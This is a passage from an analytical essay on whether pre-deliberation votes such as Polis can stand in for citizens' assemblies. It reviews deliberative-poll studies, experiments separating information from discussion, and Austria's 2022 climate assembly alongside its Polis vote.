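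The British order was much less stable, in large part because the proposals started closer together. The Pennsylvania proposals started anywhere from 25 to 90 percent, so a shift of 11 points usually left a proposal near its old rank. Seven of the nine British proposals started between 53 and 72 percent, where the same shift can move a proposal past several others. The same effect appears among the ten Pennsylvania proposals that started between 55 and 70 percent, where the correlation is only about 0.42. Opinions before deliberation are therefore a much better guide to which proposals will be popular afterward than to how proposals with similar support will rank.

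Proposals that started with very high support mostly kept it. Eight of the 32 Pennsylvania proposals began at 79 percent or more, and seven of these finished at 77 percent or more. The eighth, a campus reporting system, fell sharply after participants considered that anonymous and false reports might discourage free speech. A collapse in shared support, like the one in Britain over disclosing contacts with lobbyists, was therefore uncommon among the most popular proposals, but it also happened to less popular ones. Community land trusts, which hold land to keep housing affordable, began with majority support in both parties and lost 22 points overall.

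Military support for Taiwan is the opposite case. At first, neither party had a majority in favor, and a bridging vote would have ranked it low. After a weekend of discussion, more than two thirds of each party supported it.

The results of the two American polls also differ in places. Support for baby bonds fell both times, but among Democrats it fell 41 points in 2019 and only 7 in 2025. Support for admitting fewer refugees fell 31 points among Republicans in 2019, while overall support in Pennsylvania stayed at about 43 percent. The samples, years and some of the wording differed, so both polls could be right. But the level of considered opinion that a vote aims to match can change from one poll to the next. Opinions may also shift back after deliberation. Stanford CDDRL's *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement* describes the narrowing of party differences in 2019 as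 short-term, and Fishkin and colleagues acknowledge that some effects had faded when they surveyed participants again.

### Changes that cancel out

These percentages show only net change. If 20 people in a sample of 100 move from opposition to support and 20 others move the opposite way, the total stays the same although 40 people have changed sides. A vote taken before the discussion would match the final total exactly without recording any of these changes.

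In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues measured opinion change in 21 deliberative polls on a scale from 0 to 1. The average opinion moved by 0.092, while individuals moved by 0.203 on average, so more than half of the individual movement cancelled out.

Some of the opinion change would have happened without deliberation, because people often give a slightly different answer when they see the same question again. A control group shows how often this happens. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) had large control groups for two online deliberative polls run with Meta. The 2022 poll, on the Metaverse (Meta's project for shared virtual spaces), asked 71 opinion questions in 32 countries and had 6,342 participants and 6,101 controls. The 2023 poll, on generative AI, asked 44 questions in four countries and had 1,529 participants and 1,094 controls.

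Studies of polarisation commonly use variance, which measures how spread out opinions are. Goyal and colleagues point out that the same fall in variance can come from two very different processes. Everyone may drift towards the middle while keeping their relative positions, or some sceptics may become supporters while some supporters become sceptics. To tell these apart, they applied Kendall's τ to each question, ranking the participants from least to most favourable:

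τ = (pairs that kept their order − pairs that reversed) / all pairs

If everyone moves up two points, or everyone moves halfway to the average, τ stays at 1. It falls only when people change places.

In 2022, the median τ was 0.248 for participants and 0.296 for controls. In 2023, it was 0.327 and 0.385. Participants had the lower value on 97 percent of the questions in 2022 and 93 percent in 2023, so the effect of deliberation was very consistent. But the effect was small, because the 2022 medians mean that about 38 percent of pairs reversed among participants and about 35 percent among controls, who did not deliberate. Most of the reshuffling would have happened if organisers had just asked the questions twice.

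In the 2022 control group, the variance of opinions fell on 69 of the 71 questions, which suggests that answering a second time is enough to bring opinions slightly closer together. Among participants, variance fell on 43 questions and rose on 28, so discussion brought opinions closer together on some issues and moved them further apart on others.

Individuals can change their opinions without changing the order of proposals, because the changes can cancel out. But the software might sort the same participants into different opinion groups after a discussion, which would change the bridging scores. Discussion also gave some people an opinion for the first time. "No opinion" answers fell from 7.3 to 3.3 percent among the 2022 participants, and from 9.4 to 7.6 percent among the controls. Some people who pass on a Polis statement, and so lower its score, would probably support it once they knew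 more.

Goyal and colleagues studied a third event, held in 2021 with 38 American colleges and universities, to find out which arguments went with a change of opinion. Language models rated 6,232 statements from 116 small groups for their support of the proposal, their novelty and how well speakers justified them. Groups that heard more support for a proposal moved further towards it. One extra point of expressed support, on a 0–2 scale, was associated with a 1.6-point rise in average opinion on the 0–10 scale. The link was stronger where speakers justified their positions well, but novelty made no detectable difference. Even people who said nothing about a proposal tended to move with their group.

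This event had no control group, and people who had already changed their minds while reading the briefing materials may have spoken in line with their new views. "Justification" also meant only that a statement included examples or anecdotes. Still, the finding is relevant to Polis, whose short statements mostly leave these out.

### Agreeing on what the dispute is about

Discussion can make a group's preferences fit together better even when its members still want different things. Suppose a town has to choose one source of electricity, and its voters form three groups of equal size:

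- Group A prefers coal, then gas, then wind.
- Group B prefers gas, then wind, then coal.
- Group C prefers wind, then coal, then gas.

Two thirds prefer coal to gas, two thirds prefer gas to wind, and two thirds prefer wind to coal. Each option loses a majority vote to one of the others, a problem known as Condorcet's paradox, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the winner.

Now suppose discussion leads everyone to see the choice as a trade-off between cost and cleanliness, with coal cheap and dirty, wind clean and expensive, and gas in between. Group C still wants wind but realises gas is closer to wind than coal is, so its ranking becomes wind, gas, coal. Gas now beats both coal and wind by two to one, so it wins, although it is still the first choice of only a third of the town.

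The town's preferences have become single-peaked, meaning that the options fit on one line and each person likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite in either direction. With single-peaked preferences, majority votes don't produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and the favourite of the person in the middle wins. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, call agreement on such a line meta-agreement, because people agree on what the dispute is about without agreeing on the answer.

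A search for shared statements does not record this. If everyone agrees only with their favourite source, each source has 33 percent support before and after the discussion. If everyone agrees with their top two, the three sources tie at 67 percent before the discussion, and gas reaches 100 percent only after Group C changes its ranking. Polis collects no rankings, so it cannot show that people have come to see the options on the same scale.

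List and colleagues tested the idea on 13 issues from nine deliberative polls. They measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a single line, which in the town's case rises from two thirds to 1. This share rose by an average of 0.10 across all 13 issues, and by 0.13 on the ten less familiar ones, most of which were about electricity supply in Texas. On the three prominent issues (the British monarchy, an Australian republic and the future of New Haven's airport), it did not rise on average. The increase was larger among participants who finished with more factual knowledge (0.15 against 0.05), so people were probably not just copying rankings from politicians they liked.

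Agreement on the best option usually did not grow. It rose on only four of the 13 issues and fell slightly on average.

On eight of the 13 issues in the same data, the option that would have beaten every other in a head-to-head majority vote was different after deliberation. Some of these contests may have been close enough for chance to change the winner. Even so, first opinions were a much worse guide to the eventual winner among three to five alternatives than to the eventual order of long lists of American proposals.

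Researchers dispute how much of the increase in single-peakedness reflects real meta-agreement. Ottonelli and Porello, in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, argue that meta-agreement requires far more than its supporters suppose and leaves little room for pluralism. People have to settle on the same dimension, put the options in the same order along it and rank them by distance from their own favourite position. Someone who cares about local jobs as much as cost or cleanliness may have good reason to refuse. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation* (2021) qualifies the standard account in another way. In its computer simulations, rational deliberation tended to bring people closer to single-plateaued preferences, which allow several equally good favourites next to each other. The argument from meta-agreement does not carry over to such preferences.

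### Could the change be a distortion?

Opinion after deliberation has so far been the standard for judging a vote, but people can change their minds in a discussion for bad reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a "law of group polarization", under which members of a group that leans one way before a discussion tend to lean further that way afterwards. He attributed this to members hearing mostly arguments for the side the group already prefers, and to people adjusting their views to match those around them. If this happens in mini-publics, a count of first opinions might be closer than the deliberated result to what people would think with full information.

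Luskin and colleagues looked for this effect and two others in their 21 deliberative polls, with 372 small groups and 5,736 participants. They counted each group's discussion of each issue as a separate case, for a total of 2,601. If a distortion and its opposite were equally common, each would occur in 50 percent of cases.

| Possible distortion | What it means | Share of cases | Average size (scale 0–1) |
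|---|---|---|---|
| Homogenisation | Opinions in the group become more alike | 59.5% | Standard deviation falls by 0.013 |
| Polarisation | The group's average moves towards the nearer extreme | 45.4% | Average moves 0.022 towards the midpoint |
| Domination | The group's average moves towards the initial views of its men, or its better-educated or richer members | 44.7–48.5% | Between 0.015 away and 0.008 towards |

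Groups moved away from the nearer extreme slightly more often than towards it, the opposite of what Sunstein predicted. Socially advantaged members did not generally pull the others towards their views. Opinions became a little more alike, but this also happened in Meta's control groups, whose members had no discussion and so no pressure to conform. Answering the questions twice may explain some of this convergence.

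The test compares each group's opinions with where that group began, so it could miss an influence that pushes every group in the same direction, such as a slanted briefing document. In 2019, for example, opinion became more favourable to immigrants on all five of the polarised immigration proposals. There is no particular reason to think the briefing materials were biased, but the test would not detect a bias in material that every group read. Fishkin, who invented deliberative polling, also co-authored the test.

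The results may not extend to citizens' assemblies. Luskin and colleagues attribute them to features that many assemblies lack: participants don't have to reach a joint decision, organisers discourage shows of hands, and random assignment keeps each small group mixed. They note that other designs sometimes produce strong distortions. Pressure to reach a common recommendation is therefore one possible reason when Polis and an assembly disagree.

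Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019), in *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, tested Sunstein's law at an event run by a different organisation, AmericaSpeaks. On one day in June 2010, nearly 3,000 people in 19 cities discussed how to control the US federal budget. Within each city, organisers assigned them at random to tables of about ten. Some tables happened to be more liberal, more conservative or more mixed, so the researchers could estimate how tablemates affected each person's views.

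They also dealt with the noise that inflates raw measures of individual change. Their model divides a person's answer at a given time into four parts:

answer = general level + left–right position + view on this particular topic + random error

Only a change in a participant's left–right position or view on the topic counts as persuasion. Estimating the left–right position requires answers to at least three questions, because that position shifts all the answers together, while random error does not.

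The pattern was inconsistent with group polarisation. People who thought their table's discussion was well informed were the most likely to accept policies that went against their initial leanings. This is consistent with arguments changing people's minds, though people may also call a discussion well informed because it persuaded them. The participants came through local organisations instead of a random sample, so they may have been unusually willing to listen. As in the deliberative polls, they had balanced reading material and mixed tables. The evidence against distortion is fairly strong for events like these, but it provides little information about discussions among people who already agree.

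### When are first opinions a fair guide?

An issue's prominence only partly explains when first opinions last. People have already heard many of the arguments on familiar questions, and the structure of preferences hardly changed on List and colleagues' three prominent issues. Yet immigration was one of the most prominent issues in American politics in 2019, and Republican opinion on it moved by up to 39 points. Fishkin and colleagues think many partisans had formed their views without ever taking the other side's case seriously. Whether first opinions last may depend on whether people have met the opposing arguments, rather than on how often they have heard about the issue.

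Opinions changed least on proposals that were easy to understand and whose drawbacks were already familiar. In Pennsylvania, support for term limits for state legislators was 78 percent before and after deliberation. Support for replacing the Affordable Care Act with grants to the states was 28 percent both times, and in 2019 neither party's supporters changed their views much on the estate tax or capital gains. First opinions are also a fair guide to a proposal's final standing when it starts far ahead of its rivals or far behind them, because even a large shift may leave it in roughly the same place.

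Opinions before deliberation are a poor guide to opinions afterward when a proposal has costs that the question doesn't mention. Support for free tuition at Pennsylvania's public universities fell from 60 percent to 46 percent as participants discussed the effect on budgets and learned how many poorer students already received financial aid. Initial opinions are equally unreliable when several options have similar support, or when support is close to 50 percent and the decision depends on a majority.

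Opinions measured before deliberation mean least when people don't know what they are voting on. Most participants in Pennsylvania seemed unfamiliar with ranked-choice voting, in which voters put candidates in order of preference. The share who agreed that it was too complicated to use rose from 16 percent before the weekend of deliberation to 46 percent afterwards.

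## Is it the discussion that changes opinions, or the information and private reflection?

A deliberative poll gives participants a briefing booklet, experts to question, time to think and a discussion with strangers who disagree with them. Questionnaires before and after the weekend measure the combined effect of all of these. An organiser could add the booklet to a Polis page, but not the discussion. An informed vote without discussion could come close to a mini-public's result if information and private thought cause most of the change in opinion, but not if people change their minds because others reply to them.

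### A jury that changed its mind before the discussion

In January 2000, a citizens' jury of 12 Australians considered the future of the Bloomfield Track, a disputed road through rainforest near a coral reef. The jurors first visited the road, received briefings and questioned witnesses, in what the organisers called the information phase, and then held a formal discussion. Goodin and Niemeyer, in *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003), found that the jurors' attitudes changed more in the information phase than in the discussion.

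*Talking It Out With Others vs. Deliberation Within* (Landemore and Mercier, 2012), which criticises the study, describes how the jurors' attitudes changed. Jurors who had feared for the reef became less worried about it, and those who had worried about tourism and access to remote towns were largely reassured too. The only attitude that changed as much during the formal discussion was the fear that any decision would leave them worse off, which declined. Three quarters of the jurors rated discussion as the least important reason they changed their minds.

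Goodin calls the private weighing of reasons "deliberation within". A person imagines being in other people's positions and works out what they would say. On this view, conversation is useful mainly because it prompts this thinking, so anything else that prompts it could replace conversation. Reflection is also possible for millions of people who could not all take part in one discussion.

One jury of 12 is weak evidence for such a large claim, and Landemore and Mercier doubt that it supports the claim at all. Jurors talked a lot during the information phase. They chatted over lunch and tea, and they had to agree on what to ask the witnesses. Nobody recorded these conversations. The questionnaire also labelled the phase "information", which may have influenced what jurors later said had changed their minds.

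Goodin and Niemeyer answered the point about informal talk by arguing that people had debated the road in public for years, so something in the jury's first phase must have changed opinions in a way that ordinary conversation had not. Landemore and Mercier reply that the jurors may have listened harder because their opinion was about to count. The order of the phases is also a problem, because the information came first and could change any opinions that were easy to change, leaving fewer for the discussion to change.

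### The New Haven experiment

*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010) reports on a deliberative poll held around New Haven, Connecticut, in March 2002. The 132 participants discussed two local issues in randomised order: whether to expand or end passenger flights at the airport, and whether towns should share the property taxes they collect from new businesses. Everyone who agreed to come received briefing materials on both issues.

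The researchers randomly assigned the participants to 16 small groups. On Saturday morning, eight groups discussed the airport and the other eight discussed tax sharing. Everyone then answered the full questionnaire. The two halves of the sample therefore differed at that point mainly in which issue they had discussed. The groups swapped issues for the afternoon, and on Sunday they all returned to both issues and answered the questionnaire again.

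The table shows how far average opinion moved on scales from −1 to 1. On tax sharing, positive numbers mean a move towards voluntary or state-encouraged sharing and away from each town keeping its own revenue. On flights, they mean a move towards ending them.

| Issue and period | Discussed tax sharing first | Discussed the airport first |
|---|---|---|
| Tax sharing, first interview to Saturday midday | +0.313 | −0.012 |
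| Tax sharing, Saturday midday to Sunday | +0.090 | +0.318 |
| Airport, first interview to Saturday midday | +0.085 | +0.168 |
| Airport, Saturday midday to Sunday | −0.033 | −0.004 |

Among the half of participants who discussed the airport first, opinion on tax sharing barely moved until they discussed that issue too. It then moved by almost exactly as much as it had in the other half. Having the briefing at home had done very little. There were only two factual questions on tax sharing, but the gap in correct answers was large. Between the first interview and midday, the airport-first half went from 27 to 34 percent correct, while the other half went from 24 to 64 percent.

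The most popular policy also changed. At the first interview, state incentives for sharing would have beaten every other option in a head-to-head vote, but by Sunday voluntary agreements between towns would have won. In each half of the sample, the winner changed while that half was discussing tax sharing, and participants' rankings also moved closer to being single-peaked during that period. If the organisers had sent out the booklet and held a vote without any discussion, state incentives would probably still have won.

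The airport results look more like the Australian ones. By Saturday midday, both halves had moved somewhat towards ending flights, though only one had discussed the airport. Neither moved much afterwards. Farrar and colleagues attribute most of this change to reading and casual conversation at home. They think the results for the two issues differed because the airport was more familiar. In the year before the poll, the region's main newspaper ran 74 articles on the airport and mentioned tax sharing seven times.

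That explanation is plausible, but it rests on an imprecise comparison of two issues. Discussing tax sharing added an estimated 0.33 to the change in opinion, with a 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the study's standard errors, of about 0.17 to 0.48. For the airport, the estimate is 0.08, with an interval from about −0.11 to 0.27. Discussion may therefore have had no effect on opinions about the airport, or an effect nearly as large as the one on tax sharing.

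The experiment also doesn't show what in the Saturday sessions changed people's minds. Each session combined small-group discussion with questions to a panel of experts and advocates. Landemore and Mercier note that the results show that opinions changed, but not that arguments changed them.

### Sending people the papers in Ireland

We the Citizens, a pilot citizens' assembly held in Ireland in 2011, had a comparison group that received only information. In *Assessing the impact of deliberation and information on opinion change*, O'Malley, Farrell and Suiter (2012) followed 100 people who attended the weekend assembly, 101 who received the experts' papers on how to close the national budget deficit, and a control group of about 400 who received neither. In both this paper and the later published version, *Does talking matter?* (2020), the researchers conclude that deliberation has an effect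 separate from that of information.

| Position | Attended (%) | Papers only (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against a property tax | 58 → 40 | 53, no significant change | 59, no significant change |
| For water charges | 62 → 85 | no change | 49 → 54 |
| Against selling state assets | 49 → 91 | 53 → 49 | 50 → 46 |
| Against raising taxes | 64 → 49 | 61, stable | 69, stable |
| For cutting spending rather than raising taxes | 66 → 74 | 61 → 66 | 63 → 68 |

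On four of these questions, support moved by 15 points or more among people who attended but hardly moved among those who only had the papers. On spending cuts, the gap between the groups was small because opinion moved the same way in every group.

If the papers pushed some readers one way and some the other, net figures could hide their effect, so O'Malley and colleagues also compared how far individuals moved in either direction. Those who attended moved further on seven of eight questions, but the difference was statistically significant on only two, the sale of state assets and the return of student fees. The two expert advocates agreed on both of these subjects. The evidence that attending made people change their minds more is therefore weak, but there is much stronger evidence that it moved them in the same direction. This shared direction is what matters for a comparison with Polis,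 because a vote counts only the net result. The shared direction may have come from persuasion, conformity or hearing two experts agree in person.

The study was not randomised. The people who received only the papers had said they were interested but could not attend. Their interest in politics averaged 4.65 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.2 among attendees. The researchers sent papers to about 250 people and reinterviewed 101, but had no direct check that those 101 had read them. Attendees also heard the experts present their case and could question them, so the study compares the whole weekend with being sent papers that are easy to ignore.

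### Making people think alone

A fairer test of deliberation within would ensure that people who work alone actually do the work. Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues, in *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation* (2023), designed one with the cooperation of two US senators, Mike Crapo of Idaho and Thom Tillis of North Carolina. In the 2017 test, 402 constituents considered immigration reform, knowing that the senators would receive a report on their answers.

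The researchers randomly assigned participants to three conditions. In the discussion condition, 198 people joined moderated text chats of two to nine participants, which lasted 45 minutes to an hour. They watched short videos, weighed the advantages and drawbacks of several policies, and discussed the policies. In the individual condition, 102 people went through the same videos and trade-offs in a questionnaire that made them wait before moving to the next screen. The 102 people in the control group could view the same material or skip it.

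The researchers then asked 41 questions about knowledge, emotions, trust, satisfaction and whether people felt they had changed their minds. Compared with the control group, individual deliberation raised the average score by 3.3 percentage points and discussion raised it by 5.8. The difference between the two is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006).

| Outcome | Individual deliberation | Discussion |
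|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the session | +4 | +10 |
| Feeling of having changed one's mind | +5 | +9 |
| Enthusiasm about the issue | +3 | +9 |
| Correct answers to factual questions | +7 | +4 |

People who worked alone learned at least as many facts as those who discussed, and the difference in knowledge is within the margin of error. Discussion improved how people felt about the session and their own thinking more than working alone did. The measure of "changed one's mind" is broad and includes feeling less confused and respecting opponents more. The results do not show whether support for any immigration policy rose or fell, so we cannot tell whether a vote after private reflection would have matched a vote after discussion. People who discussed also spent several times as long on the task as those in the survey conditions, who took only 10 to 20 minutes.

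*Deliberation and internet engagement*, by Sturgis, Smith and colleagues, comes closer to the choice a designer of Polis would face. Their online trial had 6,009 participants in four treatment groups and two control groups. All four treatment groups received the same information and could post their views, but people in only two of them could read and answer what others had posted. Because many people invited to an online forum never take part, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate the effect on those who did. Deliberation shifted views on anti-social behaviour by young people. Taking part also tended to reinforce existing political inequalities, which is a risk for any plan that relies on volunteers to do more than vote.

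### Arguing with a script

*Exploring the Mechanisms of Deliberation and Opinion Change* (Tabero, Maier and colleagues, 2025) builds on a German experiment by Maier and Bächtiger (2024) that tested whether an opposing argument on a screen can replace an opponent. The topic was whether foreigners living in Germany should be able to vote in national elections. The 286 participants started out mildly sceptical, averaging 41 on a scale from 0 to 100.

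A control group read a general text about voting rights. An information group read three arguments for the proposal and three against. A third group read the same six arguments and then entered what looked like an online forum, where they replied to one argument on each side. The researchers had scripted the forum comments in advance, without adding new facts, so participants interacted only with text.

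The effect on average opinion was very small. Before adjustment, the three groups did not differ significantly. After adjustment for characteristics such as age, education and views on national identity, people who had written replies ended about five points less favourable than the control group. Among those who had been sceptical at the start, 37 percent became more sceptical after writing replies, compared with 24 percent in the control group. People who wrote replies could also list, on average, about half an argument more than the control group. Maier and Bächtiger call this a clarification effect, in which people worked out more fully why they held the view they already had.

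Tabero and colleagues repeat the German experiment in the United Kingdom and add live text conversation between participants. Three of their six groups receive the information and three do not. Within each set of three, one group does nothing more, one responds to scripted arguments and one has participants talk to each other. If informed people who talk to each other move further than informed people who answer a script, the difference must come from the live exchange. The abstract of their conference paper describes this design but reports no results. A research proposal listed by the DFG, Germany's main research funder, would extend the work on reflection and deliberation to France and Spain.

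### Why an opponent might matter

Landemore and Mercier use the argumentative theory of reasoning to explain why talking should work better than thinking alone. The theory holds that reasoning evolved to persuade other people and to judge their attempts at persuasion. Psychologists have usually assumed that it exists to help individuals correct their own beliefs, but it does this badly. People tend to look for arguments that support what they already think (confirmation bias), and sometimes more reasoning only makes them more confident in a mistake.

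Confirmation bias is useful for someone trying to win an argument. And while people are lenient towards their own arguments, they are good at finding faults in those of others. When two people who disagree talk, each one searches hard for the case on one side and checks the case on the other, so together they cover more ground than either would alone. Landemore and Mercier describe the minimum exchange in four steps:

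1. Anna argues for her view.
2. Ben examines her argument from his own, opposing view.
3. Ben makes a counter-argument.
4. Anna examines it from her view.

One person can argue both sides of a question, but Landemore and Mercier expect this to be rare, because it requires arguing sincerely against oneself. They accept that people thinking alone reason better when they expect to defend their views to others later.

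The theory fits several of the results. Reading at home left opinions on tax sharing and the Irish budget roughly unchanged. In the senators' experiment, people who worked alone learned facts but had less of a sense that they had changed their minds. The German participants met opposing arguments and had to answer them, but nobody answered back, so they were in Ben's position but never in Anna's. They could rebut the script and leave satisfied, which may be why the sceptics among them became more sceptical.

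The theory is easy to fit to the results afterwards, though. If the German sceptics had softened, one could have said that the script gave them the opponent they needed. Expecting to defend one's views did not help much in New Haven either, where everybody knew that a discussion of tax sharing was coming but few seem to have prepared for it. More importantly, the theory predicts that people will reach better conclusions by arguing, while these experiments measured whether opinions changed. Landemore and Mercier cite other research in which groups with conflicting opinions did better on questions that had a factual answer, but an opinion on property tax can't be marked right or wrong in the same way.

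### The case for an informed vote without discussion

Even if discussion does change opinions, an organiser might want to leave it out. *Citizens’ assemblies are open to manipulation* (2016), a blog post, argues that jurors should receive balanced evidence and then vote without conferring, because discussion can spread one person's bad reasoning to everyone else. The argument goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, the 18th-century mathematician whose voting paradox is better known. Suppose a question has a right answer, and each of *n* voters (an odd number) independently has a probability *p* of finding it. The probability that the majority is right is:

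*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *n*. If 101 voters judge independently and each is right 55 percent of the time, the majority is right about 84 percent of the time. If all 101 instead follow the same person, the majority is right only 55 percent of the time, as often as that person is.

The formula also shows why the evidence voters receive matters. If each voter is right only 45 percent of the time, the majority is right about 16 percent of the time. A briefing that raised everyone from 45 to 55 percent would make the majority usually right, without any discussion.

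But keeping voters apart does not make them independent. If they all read the same briefing and it contains a mistake, they will tend to make the same mistake, with no opponent to point it out. The formula also applies only where there is a right answer. It could apply to whether the Bloomfield Track was damaging the reef, but much less to whether the reef matters more than a road to remote towns. Most Polis statements mix the two kinds of question. Discussion can spread errors too, but the tests on 21 deliberative polls showed little sign of polarisation or of dominance by advantaged members when moderators and mixed groups were in place.

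### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in when participants could question experts, and which participants could. The Australian jurors questioned witnesses during the information phase, so any effect of the questioning was counted as an effect of information. In New Haven, questioning experts was part of the deliberation. In Ireland, only the people who attended could do it. If hearing and questioning experts in person is what changes minds, opinions should have moved before the formal discussion in Australia, during the sessions in New Haven and only among those who attended in Ireland, and they did. No study has tested this directly by giving one group the experts and another the experts plus a discussion. That would be the most useful experiment for anyone who wants to improve a voting platform, because a website can provide experts' answers far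 more easily than it can host a conversation.

Familiarity with the issue explains some of the rest. O'Malley and colleagues describe a Danish deliberative poll on joining the euro, where Andersen and Hansen (2007) found that opinions changed more in the three weeks when people received their briefing materials than during the weekend of discussion. Presumably most people had already heard the main arguments about the euro, as they had about New Haven's airport. But the study had no control group, and its method of asking the questions changed between interviews. Familiarity also doesn't explain the result in Ireland, where taxes and spending cuts were familiar issues during an economic crisis, yet opinion shifted sharply among those who attended. Farrar and colleagues suggest that familiar issues might differ because people may already be close to their informed opinion if public debate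 has been good, but still far from it if debate has been poor.

The jury and New Haven samples are too small to settle finer points. One juror out of 12 is 8 percent of the jury, and the New Haven comparison is between groups of 64 and 68 people. The large trial by Sturgis and colleagues avoids this problem, but it concerned online forums, where people may argue less intensely than in person.

Overall, the studies suggest that giving people briefing papers to read at home, which they may not read, does little to change their opinions. The evidence is less clear on whether discussion among citizens adds much once people have heard and questioned experts.

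### What a voting platform could add

Polis provides one part of deliberation, because voters see conclusions that people unlike them have reached. The Habermas Machine's control group had a similar experience, as its members only read and rated each other's opinions. The exposure Polis offers is weak, because a statement such as "Lower speed limits" gives a conclusion without the reasons for it. A Polis-style site could ask people to justify their statements in a sentence or two, though voters would then be judging the reasons along with the proposal.

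Other ingredients would be straightforward to add:

- a balanced briefing, with a minimum reading time like the one in the senators' experiment
- recorded answers from opposing experts to the questions voters most often ask
- a request to write one argument for each side before voting
- a second vote some days later, with a control group that votes twice without the extra material

The German experiment is a reason to be cautious about asking people to write arguments, because writing them may make their existing views firmer. The second vote would be valuable whatever else the organisers added, because it would show whether the material changed anything.

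These additions would take away part of Polis's main advantage. The median first visit lasts about four minutes, while the individual condition in the senators' experiment took 10 to 20. Many people would give up, and those who stayed would probably be more interested in politics than those who left, as the people who attended the Irish assembly were. Paying participants could help, but giving thousands of voters even a tenth of the $200 that each New Haven participant received would soon cost as much as a small assembly.

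Polis participants cannot reply to one another. A voter who thinks a statement rests on a mistake can disagree with it or submit a rival statement, but its author has usually left the site and will never see either. Nobody can ask what a statement means, offer to support it if one clause changes, or admit that an objection is right. If the developers allowed replies, the site would become a discussion forum, and the votes would no longer be independent. Software may reduce the need to choose between voting and discussion. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) examines whether automated deliberation could extend organised discussion beyond mini-publics to the wider society. If moderated discussion became almost as cheap to run as a vote, there would be less reason to look for a substitute for it.

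## What happened when a mass vote and a citizens' assembly took up the same question?

Austria ran both kinds of process on one question in 2022. Its first national citizens' assembly, the Climate Council (Klimarat), met over six weekends to recommend how the country could become climate-neutral by 2040. Between the fourth and fifth weekends, thousands of people outside the assembly voted on climate proposals on Polis. In *Creating an online conversation between a nation and a mini-public*, Paice and Rausch write that, as far as they know, this was the first exchange of its kind between a national climate assembly and the wider public. They brought Polis into the process themselves, so they are not neutral observers, but they write frankly about what went wrong.

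The Polis voters and the assembly agreed on many things, such as repairable products and better international trains. But the assembly also adopted, often unanimously, policies that had divided the Polis voters.

### Six weekends and twelve days

The assembly began with a petition that 380,590 people, or 6 percent of Austrian voters, signed in June 2020. It called for stronger climate protection and included a demand for a citizens' assembly. *Evaluation Report of the Austrian 'Klimarat'* (Praprotnik, Ingruber and colleagues, 2022) records that the governing People's Party and Greens and the liberal NEOS party supported the resolution that followed in parliament, while the Social Democrats and the Freedom Party did not.

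Austria's statistics office wrote to 2,003 randomly selected residents. Only 145 of them, about 7 percent, completed a questionnaire and said they wanted to take part. The office tried to choose a group from these volunteers that matched the population in age, gender, education, income, region, country of birth and type of area. It also asked about their attitudes to climate change. Organisers planned for 100 members but got 84, partly because of the pandemic. Only people who were vaccinated against Covid-19 or had recovered from it could attend the first two meetings, which may have kept out some who distrusted the government.

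According to the assembly's final report, *Klimaneutralität bis 2040* (2022), scientists gave lectures on energy, food and land use, housing, transport, and production and consumption. They explained where the largest cuts in emissions were possible but avoided proposing specific measures. Members then drafted recommendations in ten working groups, two for each topic. On the assembly's fourth weekend, they also questioned two members of each party in parliament and interest groups, including trade unions, industry and environmental organisations.

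That same weekend, the working groups wrote about 20 Polis statements for each topic. Some were ideas the members already felt sure of, and others were more controversial ones they wanted to test. The five conversations ran from 27 April to 8 May, with no new statements allowed in the last few days. Austria's largest tabloid, the *Kronen Zeitung*, put the vote on its front page on the first day.

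Between 5,000 and 6,000 people took part, many of them in more than one conversation, and cast about 833,000 votes. The last column of the table shows the average number of votes per voter divided by the number of statements.

| Conversation | Voters | Statements submitted | Votes per voter | Share of statements voted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food and land use | 3,617 | 1,452 | 73 | 5.0% |
| Transport | 3,142 | 2,138 | 95 | 4.5% |
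| Energy | 1,756 | 1,039 | 74 | 7.2% |
| Housing | 1,504 | 611 | 53 | 8.6% |
| Production and consumption | 1,118 | 522 | 55 | 10.5% |

These voters were unusually patient for Polis users, but there were so many statements that the average transport voter responded to fewer than one in twenty. Moderators hid some duplicates, so voters responded to a somewhat higher share of the visible statements. Even so, these conversations had more missing votes than most, which makes their rankings less reliable.

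Polis found two opinion groups in every conversation. The larger group always favoured government action on climate change and said it was willing to change its way of life. The smaller group doubted that the problem was urgent and did not want Austria to act as a global role model.

The organisers summarised the results and sent them to the assembly's members two days before the fifth weekend. The members revised their recommendations that weekend and voted on them in June. On 4 July they presented 93 recommendations to the government.

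### The proposals side by side

The table compares the main themes in Paice and Rausch's summary of the Polis results with the recommendations in the final report. "Consensus" means both opinion groups leaned the same way, and "divisive" means voters split. "Unanimously" means the report records no serious objection from any member.

| Proposal | Polis result | Did the assembly adopt it? |
|---|---|---|
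| Reduce food waste | Consensus | Yes, with a ban on destroying food (one objection) and a ban on bulk discounts (unanimously) |
| Sell misshapen fruit and vegetables | Consensus | Yes, unanimously |
| Make products repairable and extend warranties | Consensus | Yes, unanimously |
| Make international rail cheaper and simpler | Consensus | Yes, unanimously |
| Move freight from road to rail | Consensus | Yes, unanimously |
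| Recycle building materials | Consensus | Yes, unanimously |
| Put solar panels on road embankments | Consensus | Not specifically; it asked for panels on roofs, façades and car parks |
| Replace business trips with online conferences | Consensus | No matching recommendation |
| Oppose the privatisation of water | Consensus | No matching recommendation |
| Speed limits | Divisive | Yes, with five objections |
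| Set up a climate commission | Divisive | Yes, unanimously |
| Restrict advertising for climate-damaging products | Divisive | Yes, unanimously |
| Make city centres car-free | Divisive | Yes, unanimously, with a city toll as an alternative or addition |
| Put climate on the school curriculum | Divisive | Yes, unanimously, as a compulsory subject |
| Oblige owners to renovate buildings | Divisive | Yes, unanimously |
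| Make owners replace old heating systems | Divisive | In part, unanimously |
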